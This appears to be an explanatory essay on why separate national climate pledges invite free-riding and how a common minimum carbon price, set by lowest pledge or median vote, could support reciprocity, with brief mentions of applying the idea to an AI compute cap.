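# A single shared commitment as the basis for climate reciprocity, and whether a compute cap could play that part for AI

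## The free-rider problem in climate talks and the proposal to change what is negotiated

Since 1992 governments have negotiated over greenhouse gases under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that calls on its members to limit their emissions but leaves open how much each should do. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 were attempts to settle that question. In October 2015, less than two months before the Paris conference, *Price carbon*, a comment in *Nature* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015), proposed that countries instead negotiate a single minimum carbon price for all of them. Until then, each country had ended up with its own target. A carbon price is what emitters pay per ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits. Because the commitment would be the same for everyone, each country could tell the others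 "I will if you will".

The reasoning is about cooperation in general, and carbon comes into it rather late. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017), the book that followed the comment, applies it to international trade, disarmament and the washing-up in shared flats. It might also apply to AI, where the shared number could be a cap on the computing power that developers use to train their systems. Whether it does depends on which features of the climate case the argument requires.

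### A game for ten players

A stable climate is a public good because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they paid for it. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. MacKay and his co-authors illustrate the temptation to free-ride with a game for ten players, each representing a country. Cramton and colleagues reprint the game and explain it further in the preface to the book. Each player has $10 and pledges part of it to a common pot. Everyone pledges simultaneously, and a referee makes sure they pay. The pot then doubles, and the players share it equally. The contributions represent spending to lower emissions, and the doubling the resulting climate benefits.

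Each dollar put in the pot is doubled and split equally among the ten players, so each gets 20 cents. A player who gives g dollars when the whole group gives G ends with 10 − g + 0.2G. Whatever the others do, each dollar costs its giver 80 cents net and brings the other nine a total of $1.80. If all ten give everything, each ends with $20. But a player who keeps his $10 while the other nine give theirs ends with $28, and the others get $18 each. If he alone gives his $10, he ends with $2 and the others with $12 each. A selfish player therefore gives nothing in either case. When all ten reason this way, each ends with the $10 he started with.

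The referee in this game enforces every pledge in full, but this makes no difference because selfish players pledge nothing. Their pledges are individual commitments, meaning each player binds himself to a level he chose alone, whatever the others choose. A second version of the game changes one rule, so that the lowest pledge sets what everyone pays. The same selfish players then have reason to pledge the whole $10.

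The result depends on the ratio between the multiplier and the number of players. With ten players, a gift would pay for itself only if the pot grew more than tenfold, or if enough of the benefit stayed with the giver. Ian Parry, a fiscal expert at the International Monetary Fund who wrote a chapter of the book, thinks much of the benefit of pricing carbon does stay at home, because the country burns less coal and fewer of its people die from dirty air. He thinks many countries could put a significant price on carbon and come out ahead even without counting the benefit to the climate. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft accept that local benefits help, but they point out that local and climate damage add up. Suppose a ton of emissions does $60 of damage at home through local pollution and $50 of damage through the climate. The right price is then $110, but a country that considers only its own air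 stops at $60, which leaves the $50 of climate damage unpriced.

### Shared pastures at Törbel

Some communities have solved problems like this for centuries. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, spent her career studying how they do it. Her book *Governing the commons* describes Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers share summer pastures in the Alps. Every farmer gains from sending up one more cow, but all of them lose if the grass runs out. Cramton and colleagues, drawing on her work, report that the village forbids any citizen to send more cows to the alp than he can feed through the winter. Villagers who try to take a larger share pay substantial fines.

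Törbel's winter-feed rule is a common commitment, meaning an agreed rule that binds each party on condition that it binds the others. If each farmer had instead announced how many cows he would send, and kept his word, those would have been individual commitments, and the hillsides would probably have been grazed bare. A common commitment need not give everyone the same number. A farmer with a large barn may send more cows than his neighbour, and neither has grounds for complaint, because the same rule produced both figures.

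Such a rule works through reciprocity, which means doing one's part on condition that others do theirs. Researchers who study public-good games call this behaviour conditional cooperation. Unlike the selfish player in the ten-player game, conditional cooperators give if enough others give, and stop if they find that the others are free-riding on them. Ockenfels put the principle as "I cooperate, if you also cooperate" when C-SEB, a research centre at the University of Cologne, announced the *Nature* comment.

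People of this kind seem to be common. In a World Bank paper, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2009) reviewed field studies and laboratory experiments and found plenty of free-riding, but also a surprising amount of cooperation where the standard theory predicts none. The ten-player game therefore underestimates how much actual people cooperate. It is more useful for testing rules, because a rule that makes even selfish players contribute does not depend on goodwill.

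Ostrom's work supports the four authors only up to a point, however. They take from her the finding that cooperation depends on trust and reciprocity, and they want to build both into one worldwide agreement. But in the same World Bank paper, she argued that policies adopted only at the global scale are unlikely to create enough trust, and that waiting for a single global solution could waste the time left to prevent disaster. She preferred efforts at many levels at once, from households and towns to nations, with monitoring at each. Törbel is also an easier case than the atmosphere, where no country can keep out another's emissions. The village keeps outsiders' cattle off the alp, and Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster, lists clear boundaries between users and non-users among the principles in its account of her research there.

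### From Kyoto to Paris

In 1991, while governments were still drafting the climate convention, Japan suggested that each country announce its own target, under the name "pledge and review". Other countries would later review the targets but would have no power to enforce them.

At Kyoto the negotiators first tried for something closer to the Törbel rule. Many countries supported a common commitment, an equal percentage cut for all from 1990 emissions, but others objected. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, by Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, reports that the parties considered at least ten other formulas and could not agree on any. It draws on Depledge's *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (2000), a textual history written for the UNFCCC. The chairman, Raúl Estrada, finally invited the industrialized countries to bring their own numbers to the podium. Delegates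 were still discussing the provisions on emission targets when the last session began at one in the morning on 11 December 1997, according to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

The resulting targets varied widely. The European Union had offered to cut emissions by 15% if everyone else accepted the same target, but settled for 8% when they did not. National targets within the Union ranged from a 30% cut to a 40% increase. The United States pledged a 7% cut, Russia pledged no change, and Australia and Iceland allowed themselves increases of 8% and 10%. Developing countries took on no targets.

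The United States Senate had already objected to this last feature. On 25 July 1997, four months before the Kyoto conference opened, it adopted a resolution on the terms of any such treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the country should not sign an agreement that put new limits on industrialized nations unless it also put "new specific scheduled commitments" on developing countries in the same period. It also should not sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration later indicated that it would not submit the protocol to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. The United States never ratified the protocol.

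Cramton and colleagues read the vote as a demand for reciprocity, and the first condition supports this reading. They concede that some senators may have had baser motives, but argue that when calculating politicians vote 95 to 0, they have understood something about their voters. Still, the senators asked only that developing countries accept limits of some kind at the same time, not that everyone make a common commitment with equal limits or a single rule. The second condition would also have let them reject a fully reciprocal treaty if it cost too much. The vote is good evidence that fear of free-riding can block a treaty, but weaker evidence that a shared number would have got one approved.

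At later meetings, countries moved further from the search for a rule. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference, China pledged emissions equal to what forecasters expected without new policy, and India's pledge was even weaker. By the 2012 Doha meeting, where countries reviewed Kyoto's first phase, Japan, Russia, Canada and New Zealand had dropped out of further commitments.

The Paris Agreement then made pledge and review the main design. Every country must submit a "nationally determined contribution", its own plan for its own emissions. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* explains that developed countries are to state theirs as quantities, while developing countries may submit policies or plans. The negotiators hoped that repeated reviews would set off an "upward spiral of ambition". Christiana Figueres, who led the UNFCCC's secretariat at the time, was counting on self-interest.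 She told an interviewer that governments were making their pledges for the sake of their own economies, and that none was doing it to save the planet. The first round of pledges fell well short of the common goal. By the book's estimate, the pledges would bring emissions to about 815 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2030 if countries kept every one, while the whole budget up to 2100 for staying within 2°C was between 630 and 1,180 billion tons.

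Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft argue that the Kyoto negotiators were right to look for a common commitment, but proved that none can be found if it is expressed as a quantity of emissions. One failed search of little more than a year cannot prove that. Their explanation of why the search failed is more persuasive. Some economies had shrunk since 1990 and others had grown, so an equal percentage cut would have burdened countries very differently. Developing countries feared that a cap would hold back their growth, and thought it fair to share permits equally per person. Rich countries would not accept that, because they would have had to buy enormous numbers of permits from poor ones. These difficulties are relevant to a ceiling on computing power, which is also a quantity and which countries would approach from very unequal starting points.

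### Where the proposal came from

The idea of a price commitment grew out of the older idea of a single global carbon tax. Cramton and colleagues trace the first published versions to the Harvard economist Richard Cooper and then to Stoft, both in 2008, though in their journal article Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft also cite a 2004 proposal by Cooper. The price commitment added flexibility, because countries would promise a minimum price and reach it however they liked, with fuel taxes or a permit market. Each country would keep the revenue.

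The four people who made the case in *Nature* came from different fields. Peter Cramton, of the University of Maryland, works on auctions. Axel Ockenfels, of the University of Cologne, studies cooperation and market design, partly through laboratory experiments. Steven Stoft is an economist who has advised the World Bank and the American and British energy departments. David MacKay was a professor of engineering at Cambridge and had been chief scientific adviser to Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change from 2009 to 2014. In his blog post *How to design climate negotiations*, he called the *Nature* comment "the most important piece of writing I have ever been involved in".

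A week after the comment appeared, the four had finished a draft of the book *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2015), with papers by Cooper, Joseph Stiglitz, William Nordhaus, Martin Weitzman, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, among others. MIT Press published the final version in 2017, with Ottmar Edenhofer and Parry as additional contributors. According to the book's website, *The Global Carbon Price*, all 13 contributors agree on the core principle that a common commitment to carbon pricing can reduce free-riding. They differ on the form of the commitment. Gollier and Tirole would rather reach a global price through an international market in emission permits, which they think is easier to monitor, while the others prefer a minimum price.

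They argue that a country will offer to do more if its obligation takes effect only when the same obligation binds the others. Separately chosen targets cannot give it that assurance. They propose a minimum carbon price as the best candidate for the shared obligation, because every country can adopt the same number and nearly everyone who favours carbon pricing already thinks the price should be equal across countries.

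Economists had long recommended a uniform carbon price for a different reason, which is that it minimizes the cost of cutting emissions. If avoiding a ton of emissions costs $80 in one country and $20 in another, moving that effort from the first to the second saves $60, and a single price everywhere brings this about without a planner. This argument would apply equally to a world government with no free-riders. Cramton and colleagues accept it, but call the need for a common commitment the "new and probably most important reason to price carbon". In theory, an international permit market could give every country the same price, and so the cheapest cuts, even if each had bargained separately for its own allotment. But every extra permit a country won would be worth money to it and would let the world emit another ton.

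## Why separate national pledges do not produce reciprocity

Cramton and colleagues object that the pledges countries made in Paris were individual commitments, which did not depend on what other countries did, and that countries expressed them in terms too different to compare easily. Either fault is enough to get in the way of reciprocity, because a country that wants to reciprocate must be able to make its offer conditional on what others do and then see whether they have met the condition.

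At Kyoto only the first fault was obvious, because the targets were all percentages of 1990 emissions and an observer could compare them. Observers could no longer do this with the Paris pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) note in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* that some countries pledged a level of total emissions and others a level of emissions per unit of economic output. Others promised a reduction relative to what they would otherwise have emitted, and some counted reductions bought abroad while others did not.

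Countries can state their pledges in ways that make them look more ambitious. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tons in 1990 and 120 million in 2005. If it now promises to emit 96 million tons, it can call the pledge a 20% cut from 2005 or a 4% cut from 1990. An intensity target, which limits emissions per dollar of output, is even harder to judge. A country that cuts its intensity by 40% while its economy doubles will emit 20% more than before. A promise that emissions will peak by a certain year doesn't limit how high the peak will be.

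Countries that pledge identical percentage cuts can still make very different efforts. Under Kyoto, countries of the former Soviet bloc held surplus emission permits, known as "hot air", that they had gained without any effort. When nobody can measure effort, countries suspect each other. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of more than 950 campaign groups, accused Japan of shifting its baseline to make its Paris pledge look ambitious. Ostrom had warned the World Bank about this in 2009, arguing that people who fear being "suckers" put more work into appearing to cut emissions without doing so.

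### How one refusal can spread

Cramton and colleagues use an example with ten equal countries to show how cooperation can collapse even when almost all of them are willing. Nine would like to cooperate, but the tenth is poor and refuses whatever the others do. The nine differ in how many defectors, meaning countries that do not cooperate, they will tolerate. One tolerates none, another tolerates one, and so on up to eight.

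The poor country's refusal makes one defector. The country that tolerates none then stops cooperating, which makes two. That is too many for the country that tolerates one, so it stops as well. Each departure takes the count just past the next country's limit, until the most patient country, which tolerates eight defectors, faces nine and stops too.

Cramton and colleagues argue that free-riding eventually stops because nobody is still contributing anything to free-ride on. They were answering a climate policy expert who had argued that free-riding could hardly be a big problem when countries were doing so little for others to benefit from.

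The collapse is complete only because the tolerances are evenly spaced. If the country that tolerates three defectors tolerated four instead, the process would stop at four defectors, and the other six countries would go on cooperating. The example shows that a single refuser can end cooperation among mostly willing countries, but not how often this happens, which depends on how much defection real governments tolerate. Vague pledges probably make collapse more likely, since a government that cannot tell whether a partner has done its part may assume it has not.

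A common commitment alone would not solve this group's problem, because the poor country would not sign one that required much of it. Cramton and colleagues therefore want to combine the commitment with payments to poorer countries.

### Enforcing limits that drivers set for themselves

Cramton and colleagues use speed limits to explain why the common view that Kyoto lacked enforcement is only half right. Suppose each driver chose his own speed limit and the police enforced it strictly. Each would choose the speed he already wanted to drive, so the police would have nothing to enforce. Yet the same drivers will agree to a common limit lower than almost any of them would choose alone, because it also slows down everyone else. That limit needs enforcement, because each driver would still prefer to be exempt.

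The analogy leaves out changes of government. Enforcement could hold a new government to a promise its predecessor made sincerely, which would be useful even if the country had chosen that promise on its own. But a government that expects strict enforcement also has a reason to promise less. Neither effect leads a country to offer more in return for what others offer.

### Declining contributions in the laboratory and at Kyoto

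Cramton and colleagues get their main evidence from laboratory games much like the ten-player game, but played over several rounds. The players contribute, see how much the group has given, and contribute again. Citing a 1995 survey of such experiments by the economist John Ledyard, they report that by far the most common outcome is some generosity in the first round and less in later ones. Conditional cooperators cut back when they notice that others are giving less. It can help if one player commits first in the hope that others will follow, but the effect is usually small, especially when the players differ.

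Cramton and colleagues expect the same decline under pledge and review, because countries also pledge, look at the result and pledge again. The comparison is reasonable but loose. In the game they describe, players see what the group has given and play another round. Under Paris, countries also announce their plans in advance and answer questions about them, which might make a difference.

Cramton and colleagues give Kyoto as a real example. The United States never ratified it, and four more countries later refused new commitments, leaving what they call an "I will, even if you won't" agreement. The order of events looks like the start of the ten-country example. But the European Union and others stayed in, so the withdrawals stopped well short of total collapse, and the governments that left may have had other reasons.

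### The case for pledge and review

Pledge and review brought in far more countries than Kyoto had. Under Kyoto, 37 countries committed to cuts, according to Bård Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. Under pledge and review, 194 parties had submitted nationally determined contributions (NDCs) before the latest round, according to the International Energy Agency in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*.

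Letting each country write its own plan also suits domestic politics. A government usually knows better than foreign negotiators what its own voters and legislators will accept, and the Senate's 1997 vote showed what can happen to a treaty that ignores them. Separate plans also avoid the argument over formulas that had defeated the Kyoto negotiators. In a 2013 submission to the UN talks, which Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft quote, the American government wrote that it was "hard to imagine agreement on any formula". Writing a plan may also build support for it at home. According to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026), the UNFCCC has found that local authorities, civil society and companies increasingly help plan these pledges and carry them out.

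Harstad, an economist at the University of Oslo, built a formal model in which pledge and review can be the better choice. In the model, parties bargain by each proposing their own contribution to a public good, and the pledges take effect only if the parties accept the whole set. Otherwise, everyone has to wait. No party knows exactly how much delay the others will tolerate, so a low offer risks delaying the deal. This gives each party a reason to offer more than it would if it acted alone.

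Economists often describe the outcome of bargaining with a formula that John Nash proposed, in which the parties end up with whatever maximizes the product of their gains. Harstad finds a lopsided version of this. When party i chooses its pledge, the outcome is as if it maximized

u₁^(wᵢ₁) × u₂^(wᵢ₂) × … × uₙ^(wᵢₙ),

where uⱼ is the gain to party j and wᵢⱼ is the weight that party j's gain receives in party i's pledge. If everyone's gain had the same weight in every pledge, the parties would be acting as a group. In Harstad's game the weights depend on the uncertainty about how long others will wait, and they differ from one pledge to the next. The pledges are therefore inefficient, meaning that another set could make some parties better off and none worse off.

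Countries might still prefer separate pledges to a more demanding negotiation, because smaller cuts make it easier for more of them to take part. Harstad describes Kyoto as deep but narrow and Paris as broad but shallow. Which approach reduces emissions more depends on how many countries take part and how much each one cuts. For example, ten countries that each cut 20 units of emissions cut 200 in total. Thirty countries cut only 150 if each cuts five, but 240 if each cuts eight.

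Economists disagree about which case is more realistic. Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compare the two treaties in a related model and also find a large coalition under Paris and a small one under Kyoto. In a large set of the economies they examine, however, at least one country is better off under Kyoto than under Paris, and none is worse off. In the version he published in 2023, Harstad says only that his model's predictions are "arguably consistent" with the differences between the two treaties.

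Harstad's game also contains more reciprocity than the Paris Agreement does. Its parties can hold out against a set of pledges they consider too weak, so each pledge depends a little on the others. Under Paris, a country can submit a new pledge without anyone's approval. Harstad also does not defend shallow agreements for their own sake. He thinks linking climate policy to trade would be useful mainly because a coalition could then bargain for deeper cuts without losing too many members.

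### An experiment on review

Barrett and Dannenberg tested pledge and review with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of five. Each student had five cheap chips worth 10 cents apiece and 15 expensive ones worth €1 apiece, and could keep them or contribute them. Every chip contributed, cheap or expensive, paid each member of the group five cents. A disaster would cost every player €20, and it was certain to happen if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, the probability of disaster was (100 − Q)/50, where Q is the number of chips contributed, so it reached zero when everyone contributed everything.

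The risk began to fall only after the group had contributed 50 chips. The group owned just 25 cheap chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up expensive ones. Each chip past the first 50 lowered the risk by two percentage points, which was worth 40 cents on average to each player. With the five-cent payment added, an expensive chip past that point returned 45 cents to its giver and €2.25 to the whole group, but it cost the giver €1. A selfish player would therefore keep his expensive chips whatever the others did. If everyone did this, the disaster was certain, and even the cheap chips were not worth giving. Including the €19 that each player started with and could not contribute, full cooperation would have left each player with €24, and complete selfishness with €14.50.

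Players first proposed targets for their group, and the middle proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a contribution and afterwards contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, but everyone could see all the numbers. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). They did this after the pledges in one version, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third. The fourth version had no grading.

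Barrett and Dannenberg found that grading affected players' pledges more than their contributions. Players who expected grades set higher targets and pledged more. But in every version, the average pledge was lower than the target required, and the average contribution was lower than the pledge. Grading after the pledges or halfway through made no statistically significant difference to contributions. When grading came at the end, contributions were 19% higher than in the version without grades, which reduced the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. Even that difference could plausibly be due to chance (P = .112).

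Free-riders greatly reduced what their groups gave. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free-rider. Of the 39 groups, the 11 successful ones, which gave at least 75 chips, had 0.09 free-riders on average, while the six unsuccessful ones, which gave 50 or fewer, had 1.66. In groups with free-riders, the conditional cooperators gave less in the second stage, much as the countries in the unravelling example do.

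Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review harms cooperation, and they recommend keeping it and adding other measures. In some ways their experiment favored pledge and review, because the groups were small and everyone contributed the same chips, which made contributions easy to compare. But each group pledged and contributed only once for real money, so the experiment cannot test Cramton and colleagues' prediction about whether pledges rise or fall over successive rounds.

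### What has happened to the Paris pledges

Cramton and colleagues expected that reviewing individual commitments would "fail to significantly increase ambition", and thought it would probably lead to a "ratcheting down of cooperation".

So far the weaker form has held up well. Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the cuts that the Paris goals require. Carbon Brief summarizes the October 2026 assessment in *UNEP* (2026). If countries kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall 11–15% from 2025 levels by 2035. Emissions would need to fall 45% to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, and even then warming would first peak at about 1.7–1.8°C.

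A week later the UNFCCC published its figures, which The Straits Times reported in *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The pledges of 154 countries would put emissions in 2035 only 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below if countries also met their conditional targets. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of 37%. UNEP measures cuts from 2025 and the UNFCCC from 2019, so the two UN bodies' percentages are not directly comparable.

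New rounds of pledges have not closed much of the gap. The IEA finds that the latest pledges imply no faster annual cuts than the previous ones, which ran to 2030. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) describes climate action as having essentially stalled for five years. It projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier, and 2.7°C under current policies.

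The United States began its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. American emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver seems to have narrowed, largely because the withdrawal led UNEP to replace the American pledge in its calculations with current American policies.

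There has been no general collapse, however. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that November's climate conference in Turkey, counts 167 parties that had submitted new pledges, despite the American exit. Global emissions have kept rising since Paris, but Carbon Brief puts average growth at 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. The draft declares that the Paris Agreement "is working", noting that some projections before Paris had warming above 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans.

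It is hard to know how much of this improvement to credit to Paris. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, published on a website that argues for carbon pricing, attributes much of it to China. China accounted for 89% of the growth in world coal use between 1990 and 2011, and forecasters expected that growth to continue. By 2014, however, China had almost stopped increasing its coal use because of smog, so on this account its pledge recorded a decision it had already made. The falling cost of solar and wind power would also have reduced emissions without any treaty, though Paris may have helped to speed this up.

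Other countries stayed when the United States left, which may mean that they are not reciprocating one another's efforts. If countries pledge only what already suits them, as Figueres said they did, one country's departure gives the others no reason to do less. Cooperation can break down only where countries were doing more than suited them because they expected others to do the same. The pledges since 2015 therefore fit the claim that separate commitments stay close to self-interest better than they fit the claim that such commitments decline.

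## How one shared number changes what a self-interested country will offer

If countries pledge only what already suits them, getting larger pledges requires changing either their preferences or the rule that turns pledges into obligations. Cramton and colleagues want to change the rule. In the second version of their ten-player game, the referee collects from every player the lowest amount that anyone pledged. This lowest-pledge rule produces a uniform common commitment, which sets the same number for every party.

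If the lowest pledge is m dollars, the players put 10m in the pot, the pot doubles to 20m, and each player gets back 2m. Each ends with 10 − m + 2m, or 10 + m dollars. Under separate pledges, an extra dollar costs its giver 80 cents net. Under the new rule, raising the lowest pledge by a dollar leaves each player a dollar better off, because the other nine also pay a dollar more.

Suppose the lowest pledge among the other nine players is $6. If the tenth player pledges $4, everyone pays $4 and he ends with $14. If he pledges anything from $6 to $10, he pays $6 and ends with $16. He doesn't know beforehand what the others will pledge, but pledging $10 never leaves him worse off than pledging less, and sometimes leaves him better off. Selfish players therefore have reason to pledge $10, and if they all do, each ends with $20. The referee even has less to enforce than before, because he never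 makes anyone pay more than the lowest pledge.

### Ten countries with a carbon price

Cramton and colleagues then apply the rule to carbon prices. They imagine a world of ten identical countries, where each ton of emissions does $50 of damage, or $5 to each country. Because each country keeps its own revenue, the price itself only moves money within that country.

A selfish country acting alone would set a price of $5 per ton. A higher price could discourage activity that is worth $6 per ton to its own people and does them only $5 of damage. The country would rather allow that activity and gain $1, even though the other nine countries together lose $45.

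Under the lowest-pledge rule, the same country has to consider what happens when all ten charge the same price. If the price is $40, someone in each country will emit a ton that is worth $41 to them. Each country gains $41 from its own ton but suffers $50 of damage from all ten, so it loses $9. If the price is $60, each country gives up a ton worth $59 to avoid $50 of damage, and again loses $9. Every country is best off at $50. This is its preferred common price, the carbon price it would choose if every country had to adopt the same one.

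A country's pledge affects the outcome only if it is the lowest, because the lowest pledge sets the price for everyone. Each country should therefore choose its pledge as if it were setting the price for the whole world. That makes $50 the sensible pledge for all ten countries, which is ten times what they offered before, even though they are just as selfish.

### Countries that differ

Real countries differ in how much climate damage they suffer and in how cheaply they can cut emissions. Suppose a worldwide carbon price of P cuts world emissions by kP tons, where k is a constant. One country makes a share s of those cuts and suffers d dollars of damage from each ton emitted anywhere.

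The country cuts its own emissions by skP tons. The easiest cuts cost almost nothing per ton and the hardest cost about P, since nobody would spend more than P to avoid paying P. The average cost is therefore P/2 per ton, and the total is skP²/2. Cramton and colleagues use the same formula in an example where a $30 price reduces a country's emissions from 1 billion tons to 0.8 billion, which costs $30 × 0.2 billion ÷ 2, or $3 billion. The government collects $24 billion in revenue, but that money stays in the country.

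The country's net gain depends on whether it acts alone or with everyone else:

- Alone, it gains d × skP − skP²/2, which is largest when P = d.
- Under a common price, it gains d × kP − skP²/2, which is largest when P = d/s.

A given carbon price costs a country the same whether it adopts the price alone or every country does, but under a common price it benefits from everyone's cuts. A country that makes a tenth of the world's cuts gets ten tons of reductions for each ton it cuts, so it will accept a price ten times as high.

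This matters most for small countries, which have the least reason to act alone. Take a country a tenth the size of those in the book's example, with d = $0.50 and s = 0.01. On its own it would charge 50 cents a ton, but it would prefer a common price of $50, the same as the larger countries would.

Cramton and colleagues make a similar point about the European Union. They guess it would favour a timid price of about €25 a ton. But if it argued for €35 and the others accepted, China and the United States would have to charge €35 too, which would at least quadruple the effect of the extra €10.

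A country prefers a lower common price if it suffers less damage or has more of the world's cheap cuts on its territory. Suppose ten countries each make a tenth of the cuts. Eight suffer $5 of damage per ton and prefer a common price of $50. One suffers $2 and prefers $20, and one suffers $8 and prefers $80. The damages still add up to $50, so $50 is still the best price for the world. If each dollar on the common price cuts world emissions by a million tons, the annual gains are as follows.

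| Gain in millions of dollars | Separate prices | Lowest pledge ($20) | Median vote ($50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country with $5 of damage | 23.75 | 80 | 125 |
| The country with $2 of damage | 9.8 | 20 | −25 |
| The country with $8 of damage | 36.8 | 140 | 275 |
| World | 236.6 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Share of the largest possible gain | 19% | 64% | 100% |

Under the lowest-pledge rule, the reluctant country costs the world 36% of the possible gain, but all ten countries still do better than they would separately. If the countries instead adopt the median of their preferred prices, the world gets the whole gain, but the reluctant country loses $25 million and would be about $35 million better off with no agreement. Raising the shared price from $20 to $50 costs that country $45 million and brings the other nine $495 million, so they could easily afford to compensate it.

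### Weitzman's World Climate Assembly

In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2016), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman worked out what would happen if a world assembly set a minimum carbon price for all countries by majority vote. Each country would cast one vote on behalf of each citizen.

Weitzman argues that a common price creates a "countervailing force" against self-interest. A country would want a price that applied only to itself to be low, to limit the cost of cutting emissions. If the same price applied to everyone, the country would also have a reason to want it high, because a higher price would make other countries cut more. A country that bargains over its own emissions limit has no such incentive, because its limit does not change anyone else's.

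His formula for the price that voter i prefers is

Pᵢ = P* × (dᵢ / d̄) × (s̄ / sᵢ),

where P* is the best price for the world and d̄ and s̄ are averages. In his version, s measures how many tons a voter's emissions fall when the price rises by a dollar. The formula is equivalent to P = d/s above. Someone who suffers twice the average damage wants twice the efficient price, and someone whose emissions respond twice as strongly as average wants half of it. If everyone's emissions respond equally, each voter wants the price that would be best for the world if everyone suffered as much as he does. In the example above, the country with $8 of damage wants ten times $8.

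Each voter is happier as the price approaches their preferred level from either side. When this is true, the median preferred price defeats any alternative in a majority vote, because at least half the voters would oppose raising it and at least half would oppose lowering it. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a voter who already wants a price above the median can't raise the median by asking for still more.

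The median price isn't necessarily the best one. In an earlier paper, *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (Weitzman, 2014), he showed that, under some further assumptions, the vote comes as close to the efficient price as the median benefit per person is to the mean. If everyone's emissions respond equally, the winning price is

P* × (median damage ÷ mean damage).

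Suppose six of ten equally large countries each suffer $3 of damage per ton and the other four each suffer $8. The mean is $5, so the best price is $50, but the median is $3, so a majority vote sets the price at $30. If six suffer $7 and four suffer $2, the best price is still $50, but the majority sets it at $70. In both cases, voting gives the world 84% of the possible gain. The lowest-pledge rule would do just as well in the first case, but in the second it would give a price of $20 and only 64% of the gain.

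Weitzman thinks the voted price would probably be close to the efficient one, though he admits the general case takes "a bit of wishful thinking". His numerical evidence is a calculation by the economist Matthew Kotchen, who found a voted price of $51 a ton where the efficient price was $40. Weitzman calls the two figures essentially indistinguishable because the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. He notes that other studies put the efficient price anywhere from under $10 to over $100.

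That is a weak defence, because the estimates are so uncertain that the real gap could also be much larger. A better defence is that the world loses little of the possible gain when the price is moderately wrong. In this model, the share lost is the square of the proportional error in the price. If the best price is $40, a price of $51 is 27.5% too high and loses less than 8% of the gain.

The formulas also assume that each extra ton does the same damage as the last. Weitzman considers this reasonable for periods of five or ten years, because a few years' emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air. A more serious difficulty is persuading countries to accept the vote. In the 2017 revision of the paper, Weitzman calls it "truly a heroic assumption" that enough of them would give up their freedom to pollute.

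### When everyone expects nothing

A selfish player has a weaker reason to pledge $10 under the lowest-pledge rule than to give nothing under separate pledges. If the other nine pledge nothing, he ends with $10 whatever he pledges. All ten pledging nothing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only his own pledge. The same is true if all ten pledge $3, or any other equal amount up to $10.

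Game theorists call the $10 pledge weakly dominant because it is never worse than another pledge and is sometimes better. A player who sees even a small chance that all the others have pledged generously should therefore choose it. This makes the equilibria with lower pledges fragile, but Cramton and colleagues acknowledge that any outcome from $0 to $10 each is still possible. They then assume that selfish players will choose $10. The theory supports the failure of separate pledges more firmly than the success of common ones, and only experiments can show what people do.

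The same reasoning applies to unequal countries. A country that proposes its preferred common price won't end up with a higher price than it wants, and proposing less could only move the common price further from what it wants. It therefore has no reason to understate the price it would accept, unless other countries are ready to pay it to accept a higher one. In that case, it may pretend to be more reluctant than it is.

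### The least willing country

Cramton and colleagues later call the lowest-pledge rule "consensus voting", because the lowest pledge is also the highest carbon price that every country would support. They do not recommend it for the whole world, because one country that pledged zero would bring everyone's price down to zero. Oil exporters may want a price of zero because a higher one reduces demand for their oil. Some poor countries are too concerned with present needs to give much weight to future damage, and some northern countries may not mind being warmer.

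They would therefore use consensus voting only within a "coalition of the willing", which leaves out the countries that want too little. Their most striking demonstration, in which ten selfish players cooperate, relies on this voting rule, which they think would fail among all the world's governments. The demonstration still shows how a common commitment changes incentives, but it works so well because the ten players are identical and so want the same thing.

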